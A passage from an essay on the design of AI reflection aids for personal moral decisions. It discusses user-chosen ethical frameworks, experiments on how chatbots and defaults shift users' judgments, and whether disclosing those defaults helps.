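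A veto rules out an act, such as breaking a promise. If Baron and Spranca are right that protected values concern what a person may do, a veto suits these values better than a threshold does. But the user has to say fairly precisely what the veto covers. A veto on "anything that could hurt my partner" would exclude both moving and staying, since either could. The wheat experiment suggests that some people don't intend their refusals to cover every remote risk, so the aid could ask whether the user means certain harm, likely harm or any chance of harm.

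The simplest alternative is to accept "I will not trade these" as an answer. The tool would then leave out the total and show how each option affects the relationship and the job. The tool needs to distinguish this answer from "they matter about equally" and "I don't know yet", because each calls for a different next step. A user who doesn't know yet may want more facts, and one who thinks two things matter equally can try a small improvement to one of them. A user who has refused may want the tool to move on.

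Some people will refuse a trade-off to avoid a hard question, and this may hurt others. An aid can reasonably ask once who would be worse off because of the refusal, and how. Asking repeatedly would be a way of overruling the answer, much as some mothers in Rutter and colleagues' survey felt pressured by repeated offers of a test they had declined. People who use surveys to set public budgets can't let one refusal decide the result, but they can report how many people refused alongside the average for everyone else.

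Designers also need to make sure that the tool records a skipped rating as blank. Many sliders start in the middle, so if a user refuses to rate the relationship and leaves its slider alone, the tool may record a 5.

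## Letting users choose the ethical framework

When users tell an AI what they won't compromise on, they set part of its moral standard. Some philosophers would let users set nearly all of it by telling the AI which principles to reason from. This seems to solve the problem of designers' values entering the AI, because the values would be the user's.

### An adviser that follows the user's principles

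In *The Artificial Moral Advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) observe that people often fall short of their own standards. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what it is made of or where the contents of the nearest bin go. Their proposed adviser would gather information about the situation, organise it by the user's moral criteria, work out which option best meets them, and recommend it, perhaps with a ranking of the others. For a user who cares about animals, it might find a restaurant that serves only vegetarian food. All its advice would be conditional, in the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this".

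Most people couldn't name their principles in enough detail for this to work, so the adviser could ask what they consider right in various circumstances and derive rules from their answers. Users could also pick a ready-made version, such as a Catholic adviser set up by a Catholic expert, or one that follows utilitarianism, which judges acts by their effect on everyone's well-being. Couples could share their values with the software, so that our job-seeker's adviser would take account of what the partner cares about.

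Users wouldn't control everything. Giubilini and Savulescu want a panel of experts to install "moral filters", for example to stop the adviser from recommending killing or stealing. Few people would object to those, but the panel would also have to decide about frameworks in which, say, wives must obey their husbands. The two philosophers also reject relativism. They hope users will move towards more objective moral codes, and describe an adviser that starts from each user's own values as a first step. Ideally, they write, it would be an adviser and "perhaps even persuader".

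The artificial moral adviser makes recommendations, so it isn't a reflection aid. But a reflection aid could also let users choose the ethical framework used to form its questions.

### A parliament of moral outlooks

Many people are torn between ethical outlooks. The Moral Parliament Tool, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities released in 2024, lets donors give weight to several. The user fills an imaginary parliament with delegates from different "worldviews", in proportion to their confidence in each. Someone equally drawn to common sense and to Immanuel Kant's ethics of universal rules might seat ten delegates for each.

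A worldview in the tool is a set of numbers, mostly between 0 and 1. They represent how much various creatures matter, whether future people count as much as present ones, how preventing harm compares with creating benefits, what makes a life or a society good, and how much risk is acceptable. Each of 19 invented charities has matching numbers for where its benefits go, as well as numbers for its scale and chances of success. The tool uses both sets of numbers to score each charity under each worldview, then combines the worldviews' results using a method the user selects.

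Rethink Priorities tried this with a parliament that roughly represents effective altruists, people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. About two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians of some kind. Rethink Priorities kept the delegates and the nine charities the same and changed the method.

| Method | How it handles disagreement | Where the money went |
|---|---|---|
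| My Favorite Theory | Follows the worldview with the most support | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximize Expected Choiceworthiness | Averages the scores, weighted by support | Shrimp welfare and an AI project |
| Ranked choice voting | Delegates rank the charities | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | Looks for an allocation that most worldviews can accept | Several causes |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | Gives each worldview a share of the budget, with or without bargaining | The widest spread of causes |

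A donor who knew exactly what they believed could still get several different answers, but they could compromise by dividing their money. Our job-seeker has to either move to another city or stay, so methods that divide a budget are less useful to them.

### What the author of the menu decides

Someone has to write the menu of theories or outlooks from which users choose. A menu of utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics would cover what most introductory philosophy courses teach, but it would leave out Confucian ideas about family roles and every kind of religious law, which for some couples would settle whether to move.

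The author also decides how finely to divide the theories, which can change the result, as splitting an attribute did in the weighting tool. Suppose an aid rates the job-seeker's options out of ten from three outlooks and gives each menu entry equal weight.

| Outlook | Moving | Staying |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | 8 | 5 |
| Duty | 4 | 7 |
| Character | 5 | 6 |
| Average | 5.67 | 6.00 |

Staying wins. Now suppose the designer lists two versions of the first outlook, one that counts happiness and one that counts satisfied preferences, and both give the same ratings of 8 and 5. Moving now averages 6.25 and staying 5.75, so moving wins. If the menu has *k<sub>C</sub>*, *k<sub>D</sub>* and *k<sub>V</sub>* versions of the three outlooks, moving leads by

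$$\frac{3k_C - 3k_D - k_V}{k_C + k_D + k_V}.$$

With one version of each framework, the lead is −0.33. Adding a second version of consequences raises it to 0.5, and adding a second version of duty as well lowers it to −0.2.

The same split can have the opposite effect under another method. Suppose the user puts 40% of their confidence in consequences, 35% in duty and 25% in character, and the aid follows the entry with the largest share. The aid follows consequences and recommends moving. If the designer splits consequences into two entries with 20% each, duty has the largest share and the aid recommends staying.

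A designer can fix this by setting a weight for each family of theories and dividing that weight among the theories in it. But then the designer has to decide how to group the theories. Rule utilitarianism, which tells people to follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, could reasonably go under either consequences or duty.

Designers also have to turn each theory into something a computer can use. Rethink Priorities represents a Kantian as someone who gives full weight to humans and none to animals, cares about justice but not about pleasure or pain, and strongly dislikes risk. Some Kantians would reject this description. Christine Korsgaard, for example, argues from Kantian premises that people have duties to other animals. Rethink Priorities' team spent many hours on the numbers and found that worldviews "could be plausibly represented in many ways".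 It also acknowledges that deontologists, who think some acts are wrong even when they would do more good, may care more about what is permissible than about how much value something has.

Users can change any of these numbers, which is more than most aids allow, but they would have to know which ones to question. In a chatbot, the translation is harder to see because it consists of written instructions. The chatbot might ask a job-seeker who picked "Kantian", "Could everyone act as you plan to?", a test that moving for work easily passes. Or it might ask, "What have you promised your partner?", and the answer could rule out moving.

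A menu also needs a default for people who don't choose. Davies, in *Enhancing Reflective Practice with AI-Facilitated Dialogue*, describes an AI agent at the University of Sydney that helps students reflect on their work placements. Students can choose from five models of reflection, named after Rolfe, Driscoll, Gibbs, Kolb and Bain, or fall back on the questions "What? So what? Now what?" In early trials, students found the selection unclear, which is unsurprising, since they have little reason to know how the models differ.

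Davies' colleague Ruby Nguyen rewrote the agent's instructions to make it a coach that asks open questions. She wanted students to be able to use it without mastering the theory first, and a simple default helps with that. But Rolfe's and Driscoll's models are built around the same three questions as the default, so three of the options are effectively the same approach. One of those questions, "Now what?", also implies that reflection should lead to action, which makes sense for a trainee physiotherapist who will see another patient tomorrow. A default ethical framework would be much more contentious, and many users would probably keep it.

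### What a programmed framework does to its users

A poor choice of ethical framework may change how users make moral judgments before they switch to another. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave deontological principles to one version of GPT-4o and utilitarian principles to another. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two chatbots, assigned at random, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all the dilemmas alone again.

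In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce a greater good. In the other half, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both theories reject it. The researchers used a method that Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski published in 2013 to estimate two separate inclinations from the answers:

$$U = R_{\text{small}} - R_{\text{large}}, \qquad D = \frac{R_{\text{large}}}{1-U}.$$

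*R*<sub>small</sub> and *R*<sub>large</sub> are the shares of harmful acts that a person rejects when the benefit is small and when it is large. Someone who rejects 90% of the acts with a small benefit and 50% of those with a large one has a utilitarian inclination, *U*, of 0.4 and a deontological inclination, *D*, of about 0.83. A person can therefore score high on both. The table gives average scores on a standardised scale, where 0 is roughly the average across both groups and all three sessions.

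| Chatbot's principles | Inclination | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological (60 people) | Deontological | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| | Utilitarian | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian (64 people) | Deontological | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| | Utilitarian | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot strengthened the inclination that matched its principles and had no significant effect on the other. About 70% of the deontological increase and 80% of the utilitarian increase remained after two weeks. These are large effects. Just after the chats, the two groups differed by *d* = 0.90 on the deontological measure and 0.98 on the utilitarian measure, and two weeks later still by 0.53 and 0.73.

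Regression to the mean, which made Teng and colleagues' result hard to interpret, can't easily explain this, because people were randomly assigned to chatbots. A more serious concern is that people judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some may have remembered their conclusions about particular cases without changing their general outlook. Lyu and colleagues think two weeks is long enough to limit this effect, and conclude that people internalised the arguments. Using new dilemmas in the last session would have been a better test.

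Their second experiment did look for effects on other questions. It had 274 American participants, including a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the deontological chatbot scored higher on the deontological measure (*d* = 0.77) and lower on the utilitarian one (−0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised utilitarian scores (0.67). All participants then rated 11 possible local government policies on scales from 1 to 7.

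Lyu and colleagues estimate that the rise in deontological inclination reduced agreement with ten of the policies, including freedom of choice on abortion (by 0.52 points) and allowing torture when interrogating terrorists (by 0.31). They found no comparable effect from the utilitarian chatbot. They had expected this, because people who judge policies by results can still disagree about what the results will be.

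It is uncertain whether talking about dilemmas changed people's politics without anyone mentioning politics, which would be a remarkable result. The estimates come from a statistical model that attributes part of each policy rating to the change in inclination, not from a direct comparison of support between the groups. People were assigned a chatbot at random, but how deontological they became was not randomly assigned, so some other trait could make a person both reject harm in dilemmas and distrust new laws.

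The participants also didn't choose their chatbot's principles. Someone who picks "utilitarian" from a menu probably leans that way already, and might change less or become more certain. GPT-4o is also an old model, and newer ones may have a different effect. *Limitations of Computational Morality* points out that studies of how moral advisers influence people remain scarce. For now, designers should assume that the framework someone picks for one decision may affect how they judge the next.

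### Choosing how to choose

Suppose our job-seeker opens the menu and asks which framework to pick. If they think only results matter, they should pick the framework whose use would have the best results. If they think they should obey God, they should pick the one their faith requires. Either way, they need a moral view before they can choose a framework. If they don't have one, they need help, and somebody has to decide what that help consists of.

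*Moral Parliament Tool extensions for donor advising*, a Manifund funding request, explains that some donors may not know the principles used in Rethink Priorities' tool or how to state their confidence in them. The developers suggest adding a brief quiz. This would make the tool easier to use, but the choice of questions could determine the result. Most people would break a promise to save a life, but few would break a promise to a friend to give five strangers a little enjoyment. A quiz that asks about the first case would make most people look like utilitarians, while one that asks about the second would make the same people look like believers in duty.

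A designer could offer several quizzes, but then the user has to choose one. Users face the same difficulty when they choose a method for resolving disagreement. Rethink Priorities' *Metanormative Methods* sorts these methods into democratic and non-democratic ones. The labels are fair, but a user who knows nothing else about the methods may well prefer whichever one sounds democratic.

Instead of choosing from a menu of frameworks, users can describe their outlook in their own words. This suits people who already know what they believe, especially if their views are an unusual mixture, such as those of a Catholic who disagrees with the Church about divorce. But the model still has to interpret what they write. "Loyalty matters most to me" could mean loyalty to a partner, to parents or to an employer, and the model's guess will shape its next question. People who are unsure what they believe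 will write the least, so the model will have to guess more about their views.

The menu could also be open to contributions from anyone. Catholic theologians could write the Catholic entry and Kantians could debate theirs, which should make the entries more accurate. An open menu would also end one company's control over the list. But with hundreds of entries, users would look at only the first few, so whoever ranked them would have much of the power that the menu's author had before. A well-organised group could publish ten versions of its own outlook. Someone would still have to act as a designer, removing duplicates and deciding which entries were too harmful to keep.

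The most persuasive reply is that the regress can stop wherever the user is content. People have always acquired their moral outlooks from parents, teachers and books that they didn't choose from a neutral position, and those outlooks can still be their own. If moral convictions had to be chosen free of all influence, no one's would count as their own. This reply seems right but incomplete. Lyu and colleagues' results suggest that people who start with different chatbots can still differ two weeks later, and both groups might be content.

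A user's contentment with a framework counts for more if they have heard someone who believes in another framework argue for it. Designers can also run a split-ballot test in which users start with a random framework, switch whenever they like and report their outlook a month later. The default did little harm if users settle on the same outlooks whichever framework they started with, but if most stay with their starting framework, the designer has in effect been choosing for them.

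### Advisers that question instead of rule

Besides objecting to the frameworks on offer, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) worry in *Rage against the authority machines* that users will think their moral work is done once they have configured the adviser, and will then do as it tells them. They want AI to act like a friend who points to the window so you can see for yourself that it is raining, rather than one who tells you so and leaves you to rely on their word. People who only follow advice don't learn why it is right, so they can't handle a new kind of case or manage without the adviser.

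Giubilini and Savulescu have a partial answer. If a utilitarian adviser tells a user to give away half their income, the user may reconsider either their spending or their utilitarianism. Startling advice could well have that effect, but advice that fits what the user already wanted to do probably won't.

Landes and colleagues prefer a Socratic adviser, an idea from Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers. It would ask users for their reasons and point out vague terms, biases and contradictions. They acknowledge that questions can carry authority too, as in "are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" They also think moral improvement means, at a minimum, becoming more willing to put other people's interests ahead of one's own, which is itself a value judgment. A designer who shared that aim would have a reason to ask the job-seeker more about their partner than about their career.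 Replacing the menu with questions would then make the designer's values harder to find.

Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, doubts that any adviser could fit all of a person's values into one consistent framework. Truths about geography fit together. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and a model can use such connections to fill gaps and catch errors. Values may not fit together in this way. Our job-seeker may really owe it to their partner to stay and also owe it to themselves to go. The conflict doesn't show that either belief is false, and the job-seeker may regret whichever obligation they don't meet. Making the two beliefs consistent would leave out something true.

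Even if an AI knew every consideration the job-seeker found relevant, the job-seeker would still have to judge which mattered most to them now. Queloz considers a user who resolves to always do what the AI recommends, and replies that this person must still decide when and how to act. That reply is weak, because the user could ask the AI about that too, but they would still have to accept the answer and live with it. The larger argument depends on pluralism, the view that values can conflict irreducibly. A strict utilitarian denies this, so a designer who builds an aid on Queloz's view has also taken a side.

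*Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (Leuenberger, 2025), a commentary on that article, turns the argument against advisers that adapt to each user. According to Hohnen-Ford and colleagues, Leuenberger thinks such advisers narrow people's moral development by extrapolating cautiously from what they already believe. For example, someone who put ambition first at 25 might get advice at 35 that still assumes they do. She prefers a general adviser that exposes everyone to competing views. Her objection seems especially relevant to a newer proposal, *Know Thyself, Improve Thyself* (Giubilini, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), in which a model infers users' values from their writing and other data. Giubilini and colleagues intend the model to track changes in users' values and help them think about who they want to become.

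Queloz accepted much of Leuenberger's point but replied, in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), that general advisers have fundamental limits too. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) defends personal advisers, provided they reason with users and confront them with gaps between their stated values, the values they aspire to and their behaviour. This would prevent some of the complacency that worries Landes and colleagues. But a gap may have causes outside the user. The job-seeker may value the relationship most but still work late to pay the rent.

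*Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas* (2025) raises the political objection that personal advisers can lead people to treat injustice as a private project of self-improvement. It argues that the public should be able to challenge the norms behind an adviser. That would be harder if every user had a different adviser, though a company could still publish the list of frameworks, the instructions for each and the rule for combining them.

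### Several mentors who disagree

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, would give users several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, such as Stoicism, Buddhism or Aristotle's ethics. They think people have made moral progress by arguing with one another, in person and through books, and that AI should contribute to these arguments. They also criticise Giubilini and Savulescu for treating consistency and freedom from emotion as plainly good. An adviser designed to be calm and follow existing rules might have told Rosa Parks to give up her bus seat in 1955. Her refusal broke the law, and anger at injustice helped drive the movement that followed.

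A Stoic mentor might ask our job-seeker which parts of the decision they can control. A Buddhist mentor might ask what they expect promotion to give them, and an Aristotelian mentor might ask what sort of life the couple is trying to build. Nobody has to average the answers, so a duplicate entry can't reverse the result. The user can also hear each mentor's questions without first committing to a tradition.

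The designer still decides which mentors to include. If three out of five focus mainly on consequences, the user will hear more about consequences. Buddhists disagree with one another, so someone has to choose whose Buddhism a Buddhist mentor is based on. If the same language model plays every mentor, they may differ more in vocabulary than in substance. Practitioners could check for this by talking to the mentor from their own tradition about a decision they have already faced, and correcting any questions that nobody in that tradition would ask.

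## Whether disclosing defaults helps

Many people who open an aid with several mentors will talk to whichever one comes up first. The designer has then chosen their mentor by setting a default, which is what the aid does when the user chooses nothing. Other defaults include the aid's opening topic, its ethical framework and the number of options it offers. Designers can't avoid setting defaults, because a conversation has to start somewhere, but they can tell users what the defaults are.

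Disclosing an aid's defaults could help in three ways. If our job-seeker knows that an aid opens with questions about work, they could correct for that by giving extra thought to the relationship. They could also pick a different aid. Even if they ignore the notice, a journalist or regulator could read it and put pressure on the designer. Most experiments on disclosure test the first of these, whether people can correct for an influence they know about. The results are discouraging, but a notice that does little to help people correct for a default could still help them compare aids or help others hold designers to account.

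### Why people keep the default

*When and why defaults influence decisions*, a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants, found an average effect of *d* = 0.68, though the effect varied widely between studies. Researchers have several explanations for why defaults influence people. Switching takes effort, and keeping the default lets people avoid a hard decision. People may take the default for a recommendation. They also compare other options with it, so switching feels like giving something up. According to query theory, they think first of reasons to keep what they have.

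Disclosing a default deals with some of these causes better than others. If users learn that the designer picked the opening framework for convenience, they have less reason to treat it as expert advice. But they still have to find out what the other frameworks are, and the disclosure doesn't change which reasons come to mind first.

### Announcing the default

In *Warning*, Loewenstein, Bryce and colleagues (2015) asked several hundred people to fill in an imaginary advance directive, a form that tells doctors what care someone wants if they become too ill to say. The form had an answer already ticked for each of five treatments, such as a feeding tube. For some people the ticked answers put comfort first, and for others they favored prolonging life. Some people learned about the two versions before they started, and others only after they finished. Everyone then filled in a second form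 with nothing ticked.

| When people made the choice | Chose comfort, comfort ticked | Chose comfort, longer life ticked | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning about the default | 46.9% | 30.2% | 17 points |
| After a warning | 50.7% | 41.2% | 10 points |
| Again on a blank form, having learned about it afterwards | 47.3% | 36.3% | 11 points |

Loewenstein and colleagues emphasise that the default still influenced choices when people were warned about it. But the warning shrank the gap between the groups given opposite defaults by about two fifths, and when each of the five treatments was tested separately, the default had a statistically significant effect on warned participants' choices only for dialysis. So the warning may have helped. It was unusually informative because it told people that other participants had the opposite answers ticked, which made it hard to read the default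 as advice.

The form also asked about people's overall goal, and more than three quarters chose comfort regardless of which answer was ticked in advance. The participants were highly educated and about 50 years old on average, and many had probably already thought about this general question, but not about dialysis. Defaults seem to matter most when people haven't made up their minds, which is often true of people using a reflection aid.

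Telling people what a default is for, as well as that it exists, may not reduce its influence. Steffel, Williams and Pogacar tested this in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016) by telling some participants how the default was meant to influence them. In one experiment, 363 students decided how much personal information to share on an imaginary social network. They shared more when sharing was the default, and the explanation didn't change that. In another, 429 online workers could take on extra surveys for two cents each. They did an average of 9.6 surveys when the extra ones were included by default and 7.0 when they had to ask for them, and the explanation didn't significantly change the gap.

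The researchers also gave away hot chocolate at a university. Without an explanation, everyone took whipped cream when it came by default, and 6% did when they had to ask for it. With a sign explaining the default's purpose, the figures were 90% and 2%. People who don't care much about whipped cream have no reason to resist the default, so this experiment is weaker evidence than the size of its effect suggests. The surveys are better evidence because people gave up time or money by going along with the default.

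Steffel and colleagues think that people fail to correct for a default because they don't know how it affects them. Its effect did shrink when people were asked to say why they would prefer the default or the alternative, as they would if they had to choose. This is gentler than asking first for reasons against the default, which pushes people toward the alternative. An aid could apply this by opening with "Would you rather begin with work or with your relationship?" It would then have no default topic to disclose, although the question would still leave out every other topic.

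Later experiments mostly indicate that disclosing a default doesn't weaken it. In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and others set a default contribution towards reducing carbon emissions and told some participants about its likely influence, its purpose or both. None of these messages significantly changed the default's effect. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) combined 23 publications, with 15,855 participants in total, on nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. About 88% of the results concerned defaults. People followed nudges slightly more often when a message disclosed them (*g* = 0.12, on nearly the same scale as *d*).

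That small increase may not be real. It was about zero under two of the three methods that Bruns and colleagues used to correct for publication bias, and 0.40 under the third. It also disappeared when they looked only at experiments that included a group with no nudge. Some of the messages asked participants to help the researchers, which would make people more compliant. All but two of the studies took place in a laboratory or online. The evidence is enough to reject the idea that defaults work only in secret, but it doesn't rule out that some notices could weaken them.

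Loewenstein and colleagues present their result as good news, because a hospital can steer patients towards comfort and be honest about it. But the result is a problem for designers of reflection aids that aren't supposed to steer anyone, because a default that works just as well after disclosure is still steering people.

### Warnings about a biased writing assistant

People who use reflection aids also write a lot, and an AI can influence them as they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant set up to argue one side, which changed what they wrote and how they answered a survey afterwards.

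Sterling Williams-Ceci led a follow-up study with several of the same researchers to test whether warnings help. It was published in Science Advances in March 2026, and Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. A control group wrote unaided. A second group saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, which they could accept by pressing tab. The suggestions came from GPT-3.5, which was instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing but saw no suggestions.

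People who received the AI's suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than the control group. About 30% of them accepted none of the suggestions, but their attitudes shifted too, even though they probably disagreed with the AI more than most.

The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. The list contained the AI's arguments, unlike the text that Rahman and colleagues' control group read, so new information is less likely to explain the difference. Timing may explain some of it, because people read the list before they began but saw the suggestions while working out what to say.

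The second experiment had 1,097 participants and used GPT-4. The researchers measured people's attitudes weeks in advance, then had each person write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI's suggestions leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier position towards the AI's, while the control group didn't move. The researchers warned some participants of the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others straight afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.

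Most people who saw the biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. People can easily dismiss a warning about this kind of influence if they think it applies only to others.

The researchers measured only short-term effects and didn't establish why attitudes shifted. People may have adjusted their views to match what they had written, or inferred their views from it. If so, a notice about the AI wouldn't change what they had written, and writing something for the other side would help more. Or the AI's arguments may have come to mind more easily, in which case an aid should help by raising the arguments the AI had neglected. Williams-Ceci suggests testing interventions that appear alongside the biased text while people are still writing.

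### Labels, and having something to check against

A simpler kind of disclosure tells people that an AI wrote something. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some people saw a label saying an expert AI model wrote the message, some saw a label saying a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. The AI label changed that increase by 0.11 points compared with no label, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so a large effect is unlikely.

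Other experiments have found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But people can judge an argument unpersuasive and still be moved by it, and Gallegos and colleagues measured people's support for the policy before and after. They chose issues on which few people had firm views, and they called the AI an expert, so a plainer label might have more effect.

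Users of reflection aids already know that they are talking to an AI, so labeling it as one adds little. They lack information about which values it tends to favor.

Warnings have worked better in tasks with right answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with help from an AI that made systematic mistakes. In two experiments, those who knew the AI's error rate, or got a general warning, made fewer errors and followed its biased recommendations less often. In a third, people who got a general warning still followed bad suggestions while the AI was helping, but they copied its bias less when they later worked alone.

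Someone classifying items can look at the item again and see that the AI is wrong. Our job-seeker can check the salary, but has no similar way to check whether they are still giving the relationship the weight it had before the conversation started.

Even exact information about a slant may not be enough to correct it. Suppose an aid makes half its users 0.8 points more ambitious on some scale and has no effect on the other half. Its designer honestly reports an average shift of 0.4 points. If every user then subtracts 0.4, the average is corrected, but the users whom the aid influenced are still 0.4 too high and the rest are now 0.4 too low.

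### Choosing a different aid

People who can't undo an influence can still avoid it if they learn about it in time. Steffel and colleagues' participants cared about disclosure, even though it didn't change their choices. Steffel explains in The Conversation's *Default choices have big impact* that people thought a default was fairer when they knew its purpose in advance, and were more interested in dealing again with someone who had been open about it. So companies have a reason to disclose their defaults, because doing so could gain them customers.

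The same finding is also a little worrying, because people trust a candid designer more while the default still influences them. Someone might choose an aid because its designer admits that it starts with work by default, and then leave that default in place.

Being able to choose between assistants also helps users only if the assistants differ. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini shifted people by similar amounts in Rahman and colleagues' experiment, so someone who switched from one to another would have gained little. Users couldn't have learned this from each company's notice unless all three companies had run the same test, so a common test would help users more than a candid statement of values from each company.

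### What companies and governments disclose now

AI companies already publish a good deal about how their chatbots should behave. OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, and Anthropic publishes its constitution and the system prompts for its Claude apps, which are the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message. xAI began publishing the prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised edit had made Grok bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Publishing the prompts lets outsiders spot some edits of that kind.

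In van de Poel's terms, these documents disclose intended values. The Reflecti-Mate baseline showed that a model may depart from them.

In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily find them. Vendors can therefore disclose such judgments instead of removing them. The order (Federal Register, 2025) requires the Office of Management and Budget to let vendors meet this rule by disclosing the model's system prompt, specifications or evaluations.

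*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's December 2025 memo, requires agencies to ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model's training, risks or test results, guidance for users, and a way to report violations. Agencies may also ask for system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, changes made by resellers, and the results of bias tests, such as those using pairs of political prompts. The memo tells agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding a model's weights, the numbers that make it up.

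Agencies had until March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it, and agencies have begun to apply it in different ways. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its buyers a letter on the principles in May 2026. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract language. The General Services Administration, which handles purchasing across the government, has mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" from its contract clause, along with the ban on embedding ideological judgments. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" to have a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively. They must also report within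 seven days any change that materially increases bias, and the government may run its own automated tests for bias.

The change in the clause matters because the ban covered only judgments that developers had encoded intentionally. A test can also find an unintentional slant that comes from habit or training data. Testing has a drawback too, because the government decides what counts as bias. Trump's order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and a vendor with different politics might have chosen a different example.

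These rules protect the government as a buyer. The detailed information goes to procurement officials, and the memo doesn't require vendors to publish it. Our job-seeker, using a chatbot at home, sees only what the company decides to release.

### A disclosure for a reflection aid

A good disclosure would have one part for users, covering the few defaults most likely to affect their decision and how to change them, and another for outsiders, with enough detail to check the designer's claims.

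| Subject | Short notice for users | Full record for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Which topic comes first | The question bank, or the instructions and a large sample of questions the AI has asked |
| Options | Whether the aid adds or drops any | The rules for suggesting, ranking and removing options |
| Ethical framework | The default, and who might want another | The menu, and the instructions behind each entry |
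| Split-ballot tests | The largest known effect on what people decide | Every test, including those that found no effect |
| Money and changes | Who pays for the aid | Funding, model versions and the date of each change |

The row about questions is the hardest to fill in for an AI that writes its own. A sample should come from real conversations, with users' consent and identifying details removed, and should count how often each topic comes up. For the job offer, the notice might look like this, with invented test results:

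> This aid helps you think about a career decision. It won't recommend an option. A recruitment company pays for it.
>
> It asks about work first unless you change the order. We tested this with 3,200 people facing a possible move. Of those who began with work, 52% decided to go. Of those who began with their relationships, 46% did.
>
> It suggests two options besides your own and never removes yours. It seldom suggests waiting a year.
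>
> Its questions are mostly about results. If a promise could settle this for you, choose "start with commitments".
>
> We haven't tested it with people who make such decisions together with their parents.
>
> Begin with: work / relationships / commitments / something else

With 1,600 people in each group, the true difference between the two openings is probably between about 2.5 and 9.5 points. The notice leaves out this range because a user can't do much with it, but the full record should include it.

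The last line may help more than the rest of the notice, because the experiments suggest that reading about a default does little to weaken its effect, whereas having to state a preference does weaken it. A designer could also repeat part of the notice when it becomes relevant. For example, after six questions about promotion, the aid could point out that it has asked nothing about the partner and offer to do so. Unlike a general warning, this would give users something specific to do about the slant. Nobody has tested such a notice in a reflection aid, so a designer should compare it with no notice before relying on it.

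### What a disclosure leaves out

Designers can disclose only the values they know about, which may not include their own theory of reflection. The sample notice mentions people who decide with their parents because its imaginary designer had thought of them. If the designer hadn't, the notice would have omitted them and looked just as candid.

Designers can't disclose values they don't know they have built in. Test results partly get around this, because they can reveal an effect even when nobody knows which value caused it. But a split-ballot test compares only the versions somebody thought to write. People outside the team can think of others if the designer lets them run the aid many times with users they invent. For values the designer doesn't know about, this access is more useful than a longer disclosure document.

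Few users will read even a short notice. In 2014 Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen reported that only one or two in every thousand people shopping for software online opened the licence agreement. More people should read a notice on the opening screen than one behind a link, though those who see the same screen every week will soon skip it. Disclosure to outsiders can work with far fewer readers, because one researcher who goes through the full record and finds that the option of waiting a year almost never comes up can tell everyone else. The finding will change something only if somebody can act on it. A federal agency can end a contract, but a researcher can only publicise the problem, which may not be enough.

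A designer might also treat disclosure as a substitute for fixing the aid. In the invented example, the company knows that starting with work makes more people move, and a recruitment company is paying for it. Disclosing the figures informs users, but a designer who can easily remove the default and keeps it has chosen the slant. The same rule applies to leanings picked up in training.

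## What follows if framing is unavoidable

A designer can defend keeping a slanted default by arguing that any other default would also slant the conversation, and that this one at least does some good. This argument has five steps.

1. Every aid has to select what it presents and put it in some order.
2. Any selection influences some users.
3. No selection is neutral.
4. So designers can't avoid influencing users.
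5. So designers may, or even should, choose the influence they think best.

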